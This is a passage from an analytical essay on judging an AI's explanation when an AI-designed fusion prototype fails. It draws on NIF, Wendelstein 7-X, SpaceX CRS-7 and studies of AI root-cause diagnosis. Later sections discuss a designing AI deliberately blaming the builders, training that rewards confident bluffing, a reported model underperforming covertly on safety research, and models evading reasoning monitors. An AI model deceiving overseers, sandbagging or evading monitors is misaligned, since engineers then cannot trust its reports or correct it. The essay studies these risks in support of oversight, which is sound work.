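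A shot in August 2014 shows how a visible defect can distract people from a likelier cause. It produced 5,500 trillion neutrons when the team had expected more than 10,000 trillion. Before the shot, physicists had noticed a sag in the capsule, probably caused by the ultraviolet light that cured the fill tube's glue and slightly melted the shell. A likelier cause of the low yield was the film's scar, which had grown large again because the capsule was moving faster. In a simulation with no other faults, the sag hardly reduced the yield, while the film and the uneven X-rays each cut it tenfold. The sag may have lowered the yield further in combination with the other faults, but better gluing alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

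Some of the mismatch remained. In the high-foot shots, measured temperatures were roughly 20% higher than simulated ones. Even after several years of work with about 50 kinds of instrument, Clark and colleagues could not tell whether they had given the code incomplete information about the targets or whether the physics in the code was wrong, which is Duhem's problem again.

### From an explanation to ignition

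By December 2014, less than three years after the March 2012 shot, Edwards could list the main causes of the 2012 failures. NIF did not reach ignition until August 2021. By then the team had replaced the plastic capsule with a diamond one and put much less gas in the hohlraum. As a result, the hohlraum absorbed about 96–99% of the laser light, compared with 84% in 2012.

Progress was uneven even when the team had a good idea of what was wrong. *Experiments conducted in the burning plasma regime with inertial fusion implosions* (2021) describes a lopsided shot in 2019 that released 50 kilojoules. The team suspected that four missing laser beams had caused the lopsidedness, and repeated the shot with all of them working. The original lopsidedness shrank, which suggests the repair fixed a real fault, but the hot center was now more squashed than expected, and the yield was again 50 kilojoules.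 After another lopsided shot in November 2020, the team adjusted the laser power to compensate, and the next shot released about 160 kilojoules.

The shot of August 2021 released about 1.3 megajoules, for a target gain of 0.72. *Design of the first fusion experiment to achieve target energy gain* (Kritcher, Zylstra and colleagues, 2024) reports that attempts to repeat the shot gave only 30–50% as much energy, because of defects in the capsules and uneven compression.

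The designers made the target more tolerant of flawed capsules by thickening the diamond shell by about 7% and raising the laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb 2024) describes the first test, in September 2022, which released 1.2 megajoules from a squashed hot center. Before the team adjusted the beams, simulations that they had checked against this result predicted that a rounder implosion would release at least 2.5 times as much energy. In December 2022, after the adjustment, the design released 3.1 megajoules, 2.6 times as much as in the first test, for a target gain of 1.5.

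The successful shot still had faults. When Kritcher and colleagues removed the large-scale unevenness from their simulation of the shot, the simulated yield rose to 13.6 megajoules, more than four times the real yield. Their codes could also be wrong about new designs. Detailed simulations had predicted that compressing the fuel more tightly would improve performance, but it did not in earlier attempts, probably because the implosions became less stable.

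Yields have kept rising since then. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports a record of 8.6 megajoules, set in April 2025, with a target gain of 4.13. The same design had released 5 megajoules in an earlier test, and the laboratory credits the difference to a better target and better delivery of the laser energy. Anyone judging the design from either test alone would have misjudged the other's yield by a factor of 1.7. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports that NIF has temporarily limited its laser to 1.9 megajoules because debris was damaging the optics.

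By 2022 the team could both forecast results and explain them afterward. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes the forecasting method. A machine-learning model learned from earlier shots how much real performance varied, and combined this with simulations of the new design. It predicted an average yield of about 2.5 megajoules for the December shot. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, the summary of a talk, puts the forecast chance of ignition at around 50% a week beforehand, although later accounts give 74%.

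Engineers with a first prototype could not make such a forecast this way, because they would have no earlier shots to learn from.

### Wendelstein 7-X: a sound build and an unexpected limit

Wendelstein 7-X is closer to the AI-designed prototype because a computer found its shape. It is a stellarator, a machine that holds a ring of plasma in a twisted magnetic field. Its designers chose several goals, including reducing the heat that escapes when particles collide and drift outward. They had a computer search for a field that met those goals, then worked out the coils needed to produce it, including 50 with irregular bends.

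After the coils were in place, physicists checked the magnetic field before relying on any theory of how hot plasma would behave in it. They pumped out the vessel and fired a thin electron beam along the field. A fluorescent rod swept across the beam's path, glowing wherever electrons struck it, and a camera recorded the points. Over many trips around the machine, these points traced closed rings, which the physicists compared with the rings they had calculated. In 2016 the team reported that errors in the field were smaller than one part in 100,000.

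Testing the machine with an empty vessel checked the build separately from the plasma physics. The test couldn't include the electric currents that a hot plasma carries, but it left the physicists little reason to suspect the coils when the plasma later performed worse than expected.

In many runs, physicists heated the plasma with microwaves, which warm the electrons first. The electrons then pass heat to the ions, the atomic nuclei that would have to fuse in a power station. *First-principles based plasma profile predictions for optimized stellarators* (Bañón Navarro, 2022) reports that the ions at the center stayed at about 1.5 kiloelectronvolts, or 17 million degrees, no matter how much heating power the machine supplied. Physicists had expected the plasma to hold its heat much better.

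Turbulence could explain why extra power made so little difference. When the ion temperature falls steeply from the center to the edge, small swirls form and carry heat outward. More heating steepens this drop and strengthens the swirls, so most of the extra heat escapes. A large gap between the electron and ion temperatures can also strengthen the turbulence. Bañón Navarro simulated the turbulence together with the temperatures it produced, and the simulated ions stopped warming at about the same point as the real ones.

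A matching simulation is limited evidence, as the NIF case showed, so it helped that other researchers had measured the turbulence directly. *An experimental characterization of core turbulence regimes in Wendelstein 7-X* (2021) compared measurements from many kinds of run. Under the most common conditions, the turbulence was strong and the central ions stayed at or below about 1.7 kiloelectronvolts (20 million degrees). In every type of run with hotter ions, the turbulence in the measured region was weaker.

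Researchers could change the suspected cause by fueling the plasma with pellets of frozen hydrogen. Gas let in at the edge of the vessel mostly adds fuel near the edge, but a pellet can carry it deep into the plasma, which makes the center denser. In theory, this should weaken the turbulence, which depends on how steeply the temperature falls compared with the density. The prediction held up in 2018, when the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, which runs the machine, reported that ions in pellet-fueled plasmas had briefly reached about 40 million degrees, roughly twice the usual limit.

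A denser plasma also passes heat from electrons to ions faster, so hotter ions alone would not prove that turbulence had been the problem. The measured drop in turbulence makes that explanation much stronger.

The optimization had worked. In 2021 the team showed that with a less carefully shaped field, the machine would have lost too much heat through collisions to reach its best results. Turbulence set the limit because the designers had not included it among the things to minimize. This counts as a design fault, even though every coil was right and the optimizer met its goals. A fusion prototype that an AI optimized for the wrong list of losses could fall short in the same way.

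Physicists took about six years from the first plasma in December 2015 to reach a well-supported explanation, and they are still filling in details. *Global gyrokinetic analysis of Wendelstein 7-X discharge* (2024) argues that two other kinds of turbulence, both involving electrons, also matter. In August 2026, *Neural network predictions of plasma confinement loss in Wendelstein 7-X pellet-fueled discharges* examined when pellet-fueled plasmas lose their ability to hold heat.

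### What a team could have without understanding the design

Both diagnoses depended on the same four resources, and a team that did not understand its machine could have most of them.

| Resource | NIF | Wendelstein 7-X | Available without understanding the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | X-ray images of the shell in flight | Field maps and turbulence measurements | Yes, if people plan for them |
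| Simulations | Faults added singly, then together | Turbulence and temperature calculated together | Yes, if the codes work under the machine's conditions |
| Repeated shots | About 50 in 40 months | Many runs on one machine | Yes, if each shot is cheap enough |
| Competing theories | Mixing or uneven compression | Several kinds of turbulence | Partly |

*Instruments* come closest to being something money can buy. But the NIF team developed some of its most useful ones only after the failures had given it an idea of what to look for. It could add them because its target chamber was built to accept new instruments.

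Simulating a machine requires an accurate description of it and a trustworthy code, but not an explanation of why the design works. Clark and colleagues' method of adding one fault at a time would therefore suit a design no one understands quite well. In 2015, each of their three-dimensional simulations took about a month on 6,000 processors, so they could study only four shots this way. Faster computers and AI agents that run simulations should shorten this work considerably, but they can do less to shorten the time it takes to make a capsule or install a new camera.

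The two machines differ most in how easily physicists can repeat a shot. The chart in Edwards's slides shows 50 NIF shots with frozen fuel between June 2011 and October 2014, or about 15 a year. Each shot also destroys its target, so the next shot uses a slightly different one. The fusion prototype would be more like Wendelstein 7-X, where physicists can run the same hardware again with different heating or fuel.

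Shots are of little use later unless someone records what happened. The Joint European Torus, or JET, ran in Oxfordshire for four decades until 2023. It was a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds its plasma partly with a current running through the plasma. Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* and found that most of JET's data is still raw and unvalidated, while many important insights are in scientists' logbooks. Those notes may be the only evidence that an odd reading came from broken equipment. The high cost of experiments also encourages physicists to choose ones that are unlikely to fail, which leaves fewer failures to learn from. Livermore has done better. Its staff can use AI to search more than 98,000 problem logs from 22 years at NIF, which include the symptoms, causes and repairs.

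*Competing theories* are the hardest to replace. The physicists knew of several ways for a capsule or a plasma to lose energy, and they could test each with a different experiment. Most of this was general plasma physics, so a team could also apply it to an AI's design if the machine worked in a familiar way. If the AI relied on an effect nobody had studied, people might have no theory to test except the AI's own.

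Two cases are too few to show how long diagnosis usually takes. Both machines are also famous partly because their teams had the money and time to keep looking until they found an answer. A laboratory that closed a disappointing machine after two years would have left no explanation to count.

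## What the designing AI's own explanation is worth

Suppose the engineers have finished their checks on the fusion prototype. The instruments agree with one another, a second run gave the same result, and a survey found 30 small departures from the drawings, any of which may be harmless. They ask the designing AI why the gain is 2. It answers within minutes that coil 7 sits four millimeters too low, that this distorts the magnetic field enough for heat to leak out, and that moving the coil will raise the gain to 10. (These details are invented, like the rest of the example.)

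The answer may be right. If it is wrong, there are three ways that could have happened:

- *The AI does not know the cause.* Neither its training nor the measurements settle the question, and it has guessed.
- *The AI misjudges the evidence.* The logs contain enough to identify the cause, but the AI overlooks part of them or misreads what it finds.
- *The AI misleads.* It knows the cause, or could work it out, and names a different one.

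The engineers would read the same sentence about coil 7 in all three cases, but each case needs a different remedy. More measurements help an AI that does not know why the machine failed. An AI that misjudges evidence may do better with a checklist or different tools. Neither remedy will make a misleading AI honest, and extra measurements may help it make a false account more convincing.

### What the designing AI can know

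Step 5 of the argument for trusting the AI is that the designing AI has the knowledge needed for a diagnosis. This is plausible for a build fault. The AI chose the position of coil 7 for a reason, and it can calculate how the field changes when the coil sits four millimeters lower.

The AI's explanation is doubtful when the fault is in the design. The AI predicted a gain of 10. If that prediction was honest and the machine matches its specification, the AI believed something false about the machine or the plasma, and it will start its diagnosis with the same false belief. An AI that underestimated turbulence when it shaped the coils will probably underestimate it again when it lists possible causes. Physicists at NIF made a similar mistake when they knew about the plastic film that held their capsules but thought it was fairly harmless. New measurements can correct an AI's beliefs, as they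 corrected the physicists'. But the AI is then learning about the failure from the same data as everyone else, and its remaining advantages are speed and familiarity with the design.

Even the designing AI may have limited familiarity with its design, because it may have to reconstruct its reasons from the record of its own work. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that such a record can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. A misunderstanding in the first step may cause no visible harm until the end. They list tracing causes through long runs as an open problem in the field.

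*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to find the error that made an AI agent fail. The researchers took successful runs by AI agents on web-browsing and programming tasks and inserted an error into each that made it fail, which gave them 303 failed runs with known causes. GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, read each run in one pass and had to name the step where it went wrong. It named the correct step in 2–4% of cases and the correct type of error, out of ten, in 18–19%. Showing it the correct solution to the agent's original task made little difference.

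Their own method, AgentScope, turns the run into a graph of steps, asks a model narrow questions about them, such as whether an action matched its stated purpose, and then picks the error that best explains the outcome. With GPT-5.1, this raised the scores to about 30% for the step and 45% for the type. On an older collection of shorter runs, the unaided model was right about the step in 21–24% of cases, and the method hardly improved on that.

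GPT-5.1 was reading other agents' runs here, and newer models would presumably do better. But the record of a whole fusion design would be far longer than any of these runs, and the AI would have to find a mistake it had already missed once.

### Whether the AI admits that it does not know

Not knowing does much less harm if the AI admits it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they do so with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) give the rates in the table below.

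The difference matters a great deal to someone who receives a diagnosis. Suppose an AI knows the cause of half of all failures and is always right about those, which is an invented and generous assumption. When it does not know the cause, it gives a wrong diagnosis at the measured rate and otherwise admits that it does not know. If that rate is 59%, the chance that a diagnosis is right is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 63%.

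| Model | How often it guesses instead of declining | Chance that a diagnosis it offers is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% |

All four imaginary diagnosticians know the same amount. The last is more useful than the others because engineers could nearly always act on its diagnoses, and they would know when to look elsewhere.

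The right-hand column is only an illustration, since guessing about facts may not predict guessing about machines. A model either remembers a date or doesn't, but a diagnosis requires a chain of reasoning, and an AI can go wrong partway through without detecting that it has guessed.

### When the evidence is there and the AI misjudges it

Most research on AI diagnosis concerns microservices, the small programs that together run a large website. These services depend on each other, so a fault in one soon causes problems in others, and the most serious alarm often comes from a service that is working properly. Diagnosing a plasma is difficult for the same reason, because when one quantity falls short, self-heating makes others fall short too.

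In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (October 2026), Luo, Gao and colleagues tested how well AI agents could find 375 planted faults, which are faults inserted on purpose in places not revealed to the agents. The faults were in three demonstration systems with 12, 15 and 64 services, and were of five kinds: an overloaded processor, memory trouble, disk trouble, network delay and lost data packets. The agents could use different sets of tools, from simple access to the readings up to programs that ranked the likely causes.

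The strongest of the four models, Qwen3.7-Plus, picked the right service in 53–85% of cases, depending on its tools. It was much worse at naming the kind of fault, with a best score of 49%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five kinds. It tended to name a fault after its most obvious symptom. Many different faults slow a service down and load its processor, so it often reported a processor fault. With only a general programming tool, it never identified a disk fault. In 46% of all runs with that tool, it found the right service but named the wrong fault. In a factory, that mistake would lead a technician to replace the wrong part.

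In 84–95% of the runs where Qwen3.7-Plus blamed the wrong service, the right one had already come up in its reasoning or its queries. The figure is high partly because Luo and colleagues counted any mention, and there were only 12 services. Still, it suggests that the agent went wrong when making its decision rather than during the search. In one case, a planted delay slowed the login service, and a ranking program correctly put that service first. Another tool reported that the most unusual reading anywhere was the payment service's memory. The agent found nothing odd about the login service's processor or memory, decided that its slowness was a side effect, and blamed the payment service.

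One tool collected observations in support of whatever candidate the agent gave it. When the candidate was wrong, the agent still kept it after 83% of these requests. The engineers could easily get the same one-sided support by asking the designing AI to justify its claim about coil 7. It will find plenty of readings that fit, because a plasma that is too cold is consistent with almost any fault.

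More evidence sometimes made the agent less accurate. When it had both the ranking programs and tools for spotting unusual readings, it abandoned a ranking program's correct first suggestion in 9.3% of runs and replaced an incorrect one with the right answer in only 3.8%. It would therefore have been right more often if it had always accepted the first suggestion.

In *Beyond Fault Localization* (August 2026), Lu, Fang and colleagues looked more closely at how such investigations go wrong. They ran nine agent systems with the model Qwen3.5-Plus on 500 planted faults in a train-booking system, and reran one of the nine with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 runs. The share of correct answers ranged from 42.6% for the weakest system to 90.0% for the one with Claude.

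They also knew the path each fault had taken from service to service, so they scored how well the agent's description matched it from 0 to 1, penalizing both missing and invented links. Even when an agent had named the right service, no system averaged more than 0.67. So an agent can locate a fault correctly but misdescribe how it causes damage. Engineers working on the prototype would need both to be right. If coil 7 is causing the failure because of its shape, not its position, moving it will not help.

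Lu and colleagues then read all 154 failed runs of the most accurate agent system and sorted the errors. Some of the commonest were these (a run could contain several):

| Error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested a link that the fault supposedly passed along | 54% | 68% |
| Never checked a specific resource, such as one program's memory | 34% | 64% |
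| Treated a silent or flat signal as a healthy one | 30% | 44% |
| Took the loudest alarm for the cause | 42% | 33% |
| Misread which side of a connection a signal described | 86% | 62% |
| Made up a cause that was not among the permitted ones | 82% | 20% |

Claude failed half as often as Qwen. When it did fail, it had usually gathered more of the evidence but misread it or invented something to complete its explanation. Two models are not enough to establish a trend. If the pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be harder for engineers to catch because they will come with an investigation that looks thorough.

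Lu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call DiagGuard. It gives the agent a summary of the available data and a list of checks that agents tend to skip. The agent must then reconcile its answer with everything it has found before committing to it. They tested DiagGuard on two other collections of faults, with six agent systems and two models, and accuracy rose in all 14 combinations they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The largest gain came from a system that had been right only 3.5% of the time.

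DiagGuard mostly made agents look at more evidence and give up less easily after a failed query. It did not reduce how often they misread signals, which happened in 11.8% of runs without it and 13.6% with it, a difference that could be chance. Engineers could give the designing AI a similar checklist, but it would probably do more to make the AI investigate thoroughly than to correct its misunderstandings.

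### Right answers without evidence

An AI can also name the right cause without having established it. For their benchmark *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) planted faults in the databases and programs that turn a company's raw data into reports. In their running example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier supplies the previous day's exchange rates. An agent that traces the figure back through the payments table to the exchange rates has diagnosed the fault. Another might read only the dashboard and a log, guess that the exchange rates are wrong, and get the same mark on an ordinary test.

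Seven commercial models found the cause in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 20% to 69%. For the average model, 18% of the correct answers were unsupported, meaning that the agent had looked at less than half of the items on the accepted path from cause to symptom. (Some of these agents may have followed another valid path that the grading did not recognize.) All the unsupported answers came from cases with an explicit error message, which sometimes revealed the cause. When the only symptom was a wrong figure, every correct answer was supported. The prototype's gain of 2 is more like a wrong figure than an error message, so an AI that had hardly looked at the data would be unlikely to diagnose it correctly.

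Investigators would still want to know what the AI had looked at. In one run, GPT-5 correctly identified the type of fault but blamed the wrong table. It never opened an available report that named the faulty link. Someone reading only the final answer would have had no reason to suspect that it had skipped the report.

The value of asking a second AI depends almost entirely on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each names the right part 60% of the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly over ten other parts (these figures are also invented). If their mistakes are independent, both are right 36% of the time and they agree on the same wrong part only 1.6% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 96% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 60% of the time when they agree. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Artifact Creation*,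 a survey of 259 works on AI systems that build things, that an AI judge may add little independent evidence when it shares the blind spots of the AI whose work it judges. Two models that learned plasma physics from the same papers, for example, would share whatever errors are in those papers.

### From planted software faults to a new machine

Hardware has received much less attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues gave four models 34 faulty pieces of circuit code, the text that software turns into a chip layout, but did not use any actual chips (*Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures*, 2025). Nineteen of the faults stopped the software from processing the code, and fifteen produced a wrong result in simulation. In one, an adding circuit combined two signals with AND instead of OR, so it lost a carried digit.

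OpenAI's o3-mini explained every fault correctly at least once in five tries. On a single try, its explanation was correct and complete 87% of the time for the simulation faults and 96% for the others. The single-try figures matter more to an engineer, because five explanations are useful only if the engineer can tell which one is right.

This study is closer to the prototype's worst case than the website studies are, because the faults were in a design. But most of the faults were simple beginners' errors in short programs, and the model received the code and an error message that often included the expected result.

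| Study | What the AI had to find | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The faulty service | 53–85% (strongest model) |
| Luo and colleagues | The kind of fault | 24–49% (strongest model) |
| Lu and colleagues | The faulty service | 43–90% |
| Kwok and colleagues | The faulty item in a database system | 20–69% (commercial models) |
| Bi and colleagues | The step where an agent's run went wrong | 2–4% unaided, about 30% with AgentScope (GPT-5.1) |
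| Qiu and colleagues | The error in a piece of circuit code | 87–96% on a single try (o3-mini) |

Nearly all of these are software faults, and the researchers knew the answers because they or others had planted or labeled the faults. Both facts limit what the owners of a failed fusion machine can learn from the scores.

In the microservice studies, each system had worked until someone planted a fault in it. An agent could compare readings from before and after the fault, and Lu and colleagues count it as an error when an agent doesn't. The prototype has never worked, so there are no healthy readings at a gain of 10 to compare with. The studies also usually planted one fault at a time, but at NIF several faults overlapped, and each hid part of the effect of the others.

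Distance matters too. With Claude Code, one of the agent systems that Lu and colleagues ran on Qwen3.5-Plus, accuracy fell from 90% when the fault was two links away from the alarm to 57% when it was five. A badly shaped coil would be at least that far from the neutron detector, since it changes the field, which changes the turbulence, which changes the temperature, which changes the rate of fusion. (The agent system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such decline, so better models may largely overcome this.)

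Perhaps most importantly, the agents were choosing among known kinds of fault in a familiar kind of system. No agent in these studies had to discover that accepted engineering knowledge was wrong, but an error of that kind may be the cause of a design fault in a new machine.

The designing AI may do better than the agents in these studies. None of the studies used the strongest models of late 2026. Engineers with a billion-dollar machine would spend far more computing time on one diagnosis than researchers spend on one test case, and they could run new experiments, which most of these agents could not. The designing AI would probably be good at finding ordinary build and operating faults and much less reliable at finding a flaw in its own physics, though no one has measured how well it does at the second task.

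### Why a designer might blame the build

So far, this section has assumed that the AI is honest. But an AI that wants people to keep its design, or that has learned to produce designs that people accept, has a reason to blame the builders. If people conclude that the build was at fault, they can keep the design and still trust the AI as a designer.

The designing AI's explanation could mislead the engineers without saying anything false about the machine's parts. The survey found 30 departures from the drawings, and coil 7 does sit four millimeters too low. But the claim that those four millimeters removed most of the machine's gain is open to doubt, because it depends on a calculation that the engineers may not be able to follow.

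An honest AI might also blame the builders. As the earlier calculation showed, anyone who starts out confident in the design will suspect the build first when the test fails, and the designing AI was presumably very confident in its own design. The engineers could not tell from its answer whether it came from that confidence or from deceit.

People who build machines face the same pull, and a rocket failure shows how two competent investigations can describe one event differently. On June 28, 2015, a Falcon 9 rocket flying the CRS-7 cargo mission to the International Space Station broke up 139 seconds after launch. SpaceX, which built the rocket, led the investigation. SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015), published three weeks after the failure, gave the preliminary cause as a strut in the upper stage that failed at 2,000 pounds of force, though it was certified to withstand 10,000.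 In the terms used here, this is a build fault, because the part was weaker than its specification.

NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018), a public summary of a NASA team's independent review of the evidence, agrees with SpaceX about most of the sequence. A steel eye bolt probably broke at the end of a strut that held a bottle of helium inside the liquid oxygen tank. The bottle came loose, shot upward and burst the tank.

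SpaceX and NASA's reviewers disagreed about why the bolt broke. SpaceX's final report called a defect in the material the "most probable" cause. NASA's reviewers thought it no more likely than damage during manufacture, faulty installation, damage from something nearby, or a break elsewhere in the strut. Their main technical finding was a "design error". SpaceX had used an industrial-grade casting instead of an aerospace-grade one where its failure could destroy the rocket. It had not adequately screened or tested the part for extreme cold and the forces of flight, and it had disregarded the manufacturer's advice to leave a fourfold safety margin.

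Both descriptions can be true. A bolt may have been defective, and the design allowed one defective bolt to destroy a rocket. Nothing in NASA's summary suggests that SpaceX was dishonest. But the two descriptions lead to different checks. If the trouble was a bad bolt, the company should check that other parts are as strong as they are certified to be, which SpaceX promised to do. If the trouble was how its engineers chose parts, someone should look for other parts chosen in the same way. NASA's team found one example, which was unrelated to the accident. SpaceX had supported a pipe in the upper stage with commercial wire ropes, despite a caution from their manufacturer.

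The reviewers could disagree with SpaceX because they knew rockets. They built their own timeline from the rocket's data, and when they thought of a rival explanation involving a leak, they had a test rig built and used it to rule that explanation out. Engineers with an AI's prototype could not match that expertise. But the design error was not subtle. Anyone could ask what grade of steel a part was made of, what margin its manufacturer recommended, and whether somebody had tested it in the cold. People could think of such questions about an AI's design without understanding how the machine works and without the AI's diagnosis.

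SpaceX and NASA never had to settle the disagreement before flying again. They corrected or reduced every cause that NASA's team considered credible, and the next rocket of that version flew successfully in January 2016. This was good engineering, but because they addressed all of those causes, the successful flight is no evidence about which one was real.

### How training can reward a convincing diagnosis

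An AI may learn to mislead without anyone intending it. Developers train many models partly on people's judgments of their answers, so the models learn to give more of the kinds of answers people prefer. This works well when people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't follow the plasma physics, they have to judge a diagnosis by other signs, such as its confidence, its detail and whether it agrees with what they already believed. Training then makes diagnoses more convincing whether or not it makes them more accurate.

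A small calculation shows how much depends on checking. Suppose people approve of a true but hesitant diagnosis ("probably the theory of heat loss, though the data are thin") 40% of the time. They approve of a confident false one 60% of the time if nobody checks it, and never if somebody does. (These rates are invented.) If people check a fraction *c* of diagnoses, the false kind earns more approval whenever

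0.6 × (1 − *c*) > 0.4

which is true whenever *c* is below one third. So with these rates, people who check one diagnosis in ten are training the AI to bluff, and people who check half of them are training it to be honest.

Rewarding an AI for examining evidence may also help. Kwok and colleagues trained a small model in several ways. When it learned by imitating worked solutions, the unsupported share of its correct answers rose from 16% to 52%, and it became less accurate. When they let it practice and rewarded it for examining the relevant evidence, the unsupported share fell to 5% and its accuracy rose from 29% to 37%. They could give this reward automatically because they had planted the faults and knew what evidence was relevant. Nobody could do that for the first failure of a new machine, but an AI already trained this way might still examine the relevant evidence.

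An AI might also deliberately do worse work than it could, as Carlsmith worries. This is no longer purely hypothetical, because OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The report was not about diagnosing machines, and it gives no reason to think that a designing AI would lie about a coil.

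Reading the AI's written reasoning might reveal this, since many models work through a problem in words before they answer. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor such reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and in its other tests the model was less likely than an earlier one to break security and safety rules. The written reasoning is still worth reading because an AI may well reveal an honest mistake there, but it is weaker protection against an AI that is trying to hide something.

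### How much trust the explanation brings back

The central claim, that a failed test forces people to trust the designing AI after all, is partly right. If the engineers move coil 7 only because the AI told them to, they are relying on its knowledge, judgment and honesty.

How much influence a repair gives the AI over the machine depends on the diagnosis. To correct a build fault, the engineers only have to follow the original drawings more closely, so the AI adds nothing new. To correct a design fault, they will probably need a new part that the AI designs, and they may understand that part no better than the first one. This complicates the suspicion that a dishonest AI would blame the build, because an AI that wanted to add something to the machine would do better to admit to a design fault and offer a replacement. Admitting to a design fault is therefore not proof of honesty, and if the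 new part raises the gain, the next test will not show what else the part does.

But a diagnosis is a much narrower claim than a design. To believe that the machine would reach a gain of 10, people had to believe that every coil, heater and theory in it was right, and that all of them would work together. The diagnosis is one statement about one coil, which is nearer to the kind of claim that Christiano thinks people can confirm once somebody has pointed it out. If it is true, moving the coil should raise the gain.

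Engineers can also use a diagnosis without believing it. Take the machine with 64 modules, one of them faulty, where halving finds the fault in six tests. Suppose the AI names a module and the engineers replace that one first. If the AI is right, they are finished after one test. If it is wrong, they have wasted one test and need at most six more. With an AI that is right half the time, they can expect to need about four:

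1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4

They benefit on average as long as the AI is right more than one time in six. Most of the agents in the studies above were right far more often than that, although on easier problems. An AI that lies could waste one test, which takes a week at the invented rate of one test a week.

This works because replacing a module is a cheap and decisive way to check the AI's suggestion. Many diagnoses of a fusion machine would be harder to check. If the AI blames the shape of a coil, the engineers may have to spend a year and a great deal of money making another one to find out whether it is right. They will be strongly tempted to rely on the AI's confidence instead of a test, which is when its ignorance, misjudgments or dishonesty could do the most damage.

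## Testing the explanation instead of trusting it

The engineers cannot follow the calculation by which the designing AI blames coil 7, but they may not need to. If the coil is responsible, some measurements should come out differently than they would if something else were. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, describes how scientists can use such differences. They list rival explanations, devise an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and start again with whatever is left. Platt was writing about molecular biologists and particle physicists, whose explanations did not come from a party with something to hide. Engineers who are testing an AI's account of its own design need a few extra precautions:

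1. The AI writes down the cause and what it predicts, before anyone runs another test.
2. People and other AI systems propose rival explanations.
3. The engineers choose a discriminating test, one whose result should differ according to which explanation is true.
4. They run it.
5. They remove the suspected cause and then restore it, to see whether the failure goes away and comes back.

### Put the claim in writing

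The explanation "Coil 7 sits too low, so heat leaks out" can't be tested yet, because the survey has already found the coil four millimeters low and nearly every explanation of a cold plasma involves losing heat somehow. The engineers should ask the AI to name a measurement that nobody has made yet, predict a range for the result, and specify what result would refute the explanation. The AI might predict that the escaping heat strikes the vessel wall in a band beside coil 7, at least three times as strongly as at matching places around the machine, and specify that a ratio below 1.5 would refute the explanation. (These figures are invented, like all the others for the prototype.) Technicians can check this with infrared cameras without knowing how a displaced coil would produce such a band.

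The AI has to commit itself beforehand because an awkward result is easy to explain away later. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that generated its own test data and concluded from it that no model could score above 85% on a task. The agent admitted that its data might plausibly be harder than real data, but dismissed the idea with three arguments that did not address it, even though an earlier version of its data had allowed a score of 100%.

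People have the same weakness. Platt quotes the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who warned that once someone has offered an explanation, "parental affections cluster about his offspring". Chamberlin recommended working with several explanations at once, so that nobody becomes too fond of one.

### Collect rival explanations

According to Platt, the blackboards at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge would have the newest result at the top. Below it came two or three possible explanations, or a list of what the experimenter might have done wrong, and below those came experiments that could shorten the list. For the prototype, the second line might read:

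- The AI underestimated turbulence, so heat escapes all around the machine.
- Atoms from the vessel wall are getting into the fuel and radiating its heat away.
- The heater beams miss the hottest part of the plasma.
- Another coil has the wrong shape.

Physicists could write this much from general knowledge of fusion machines. Other AI systems can add to the list, preferably before they are told about coil 7. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes such a process for software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Several AI analysts work in separate sessions from the same neutral record of the incident. One reconstructs the timeline, one looks for alternative explanations, one traces the code, and one checks recent software changes but abstains unless it finds evidence implicating them. If the original report already names a suspect, a fifth analyst evaluates that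 suspicion separately.

The designing AI can also suggest rival explanations if the engineers open a fresh session and present the design as someone else's work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often miss errors in their own output that they would correct in another's. It measured this "blind spot" at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which argues for reviewing work in a separate session, cites an average of 64.5% for 14 open models. Those models are well behind the current ones. They seem to miss their own errors more from habit than from lack of knowledge, since they caught more of them after someone inserted a word such as "However".

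### How much a successful test should count

Suppose that the engineers give the coil 7 explanation a 30% chance and all its rivals together 70%. If the AI is right, there is a 90% chance that the cameras will show the band of heat, because they might miss it. If a rival is right, the chance is only 20%. Turbulence, for example, should heat all the matching places about equally, though something else might happen to warm that stretch of wall. If the band appears, Bayes's rule gives the new probability of the explanation:

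(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 = 66%

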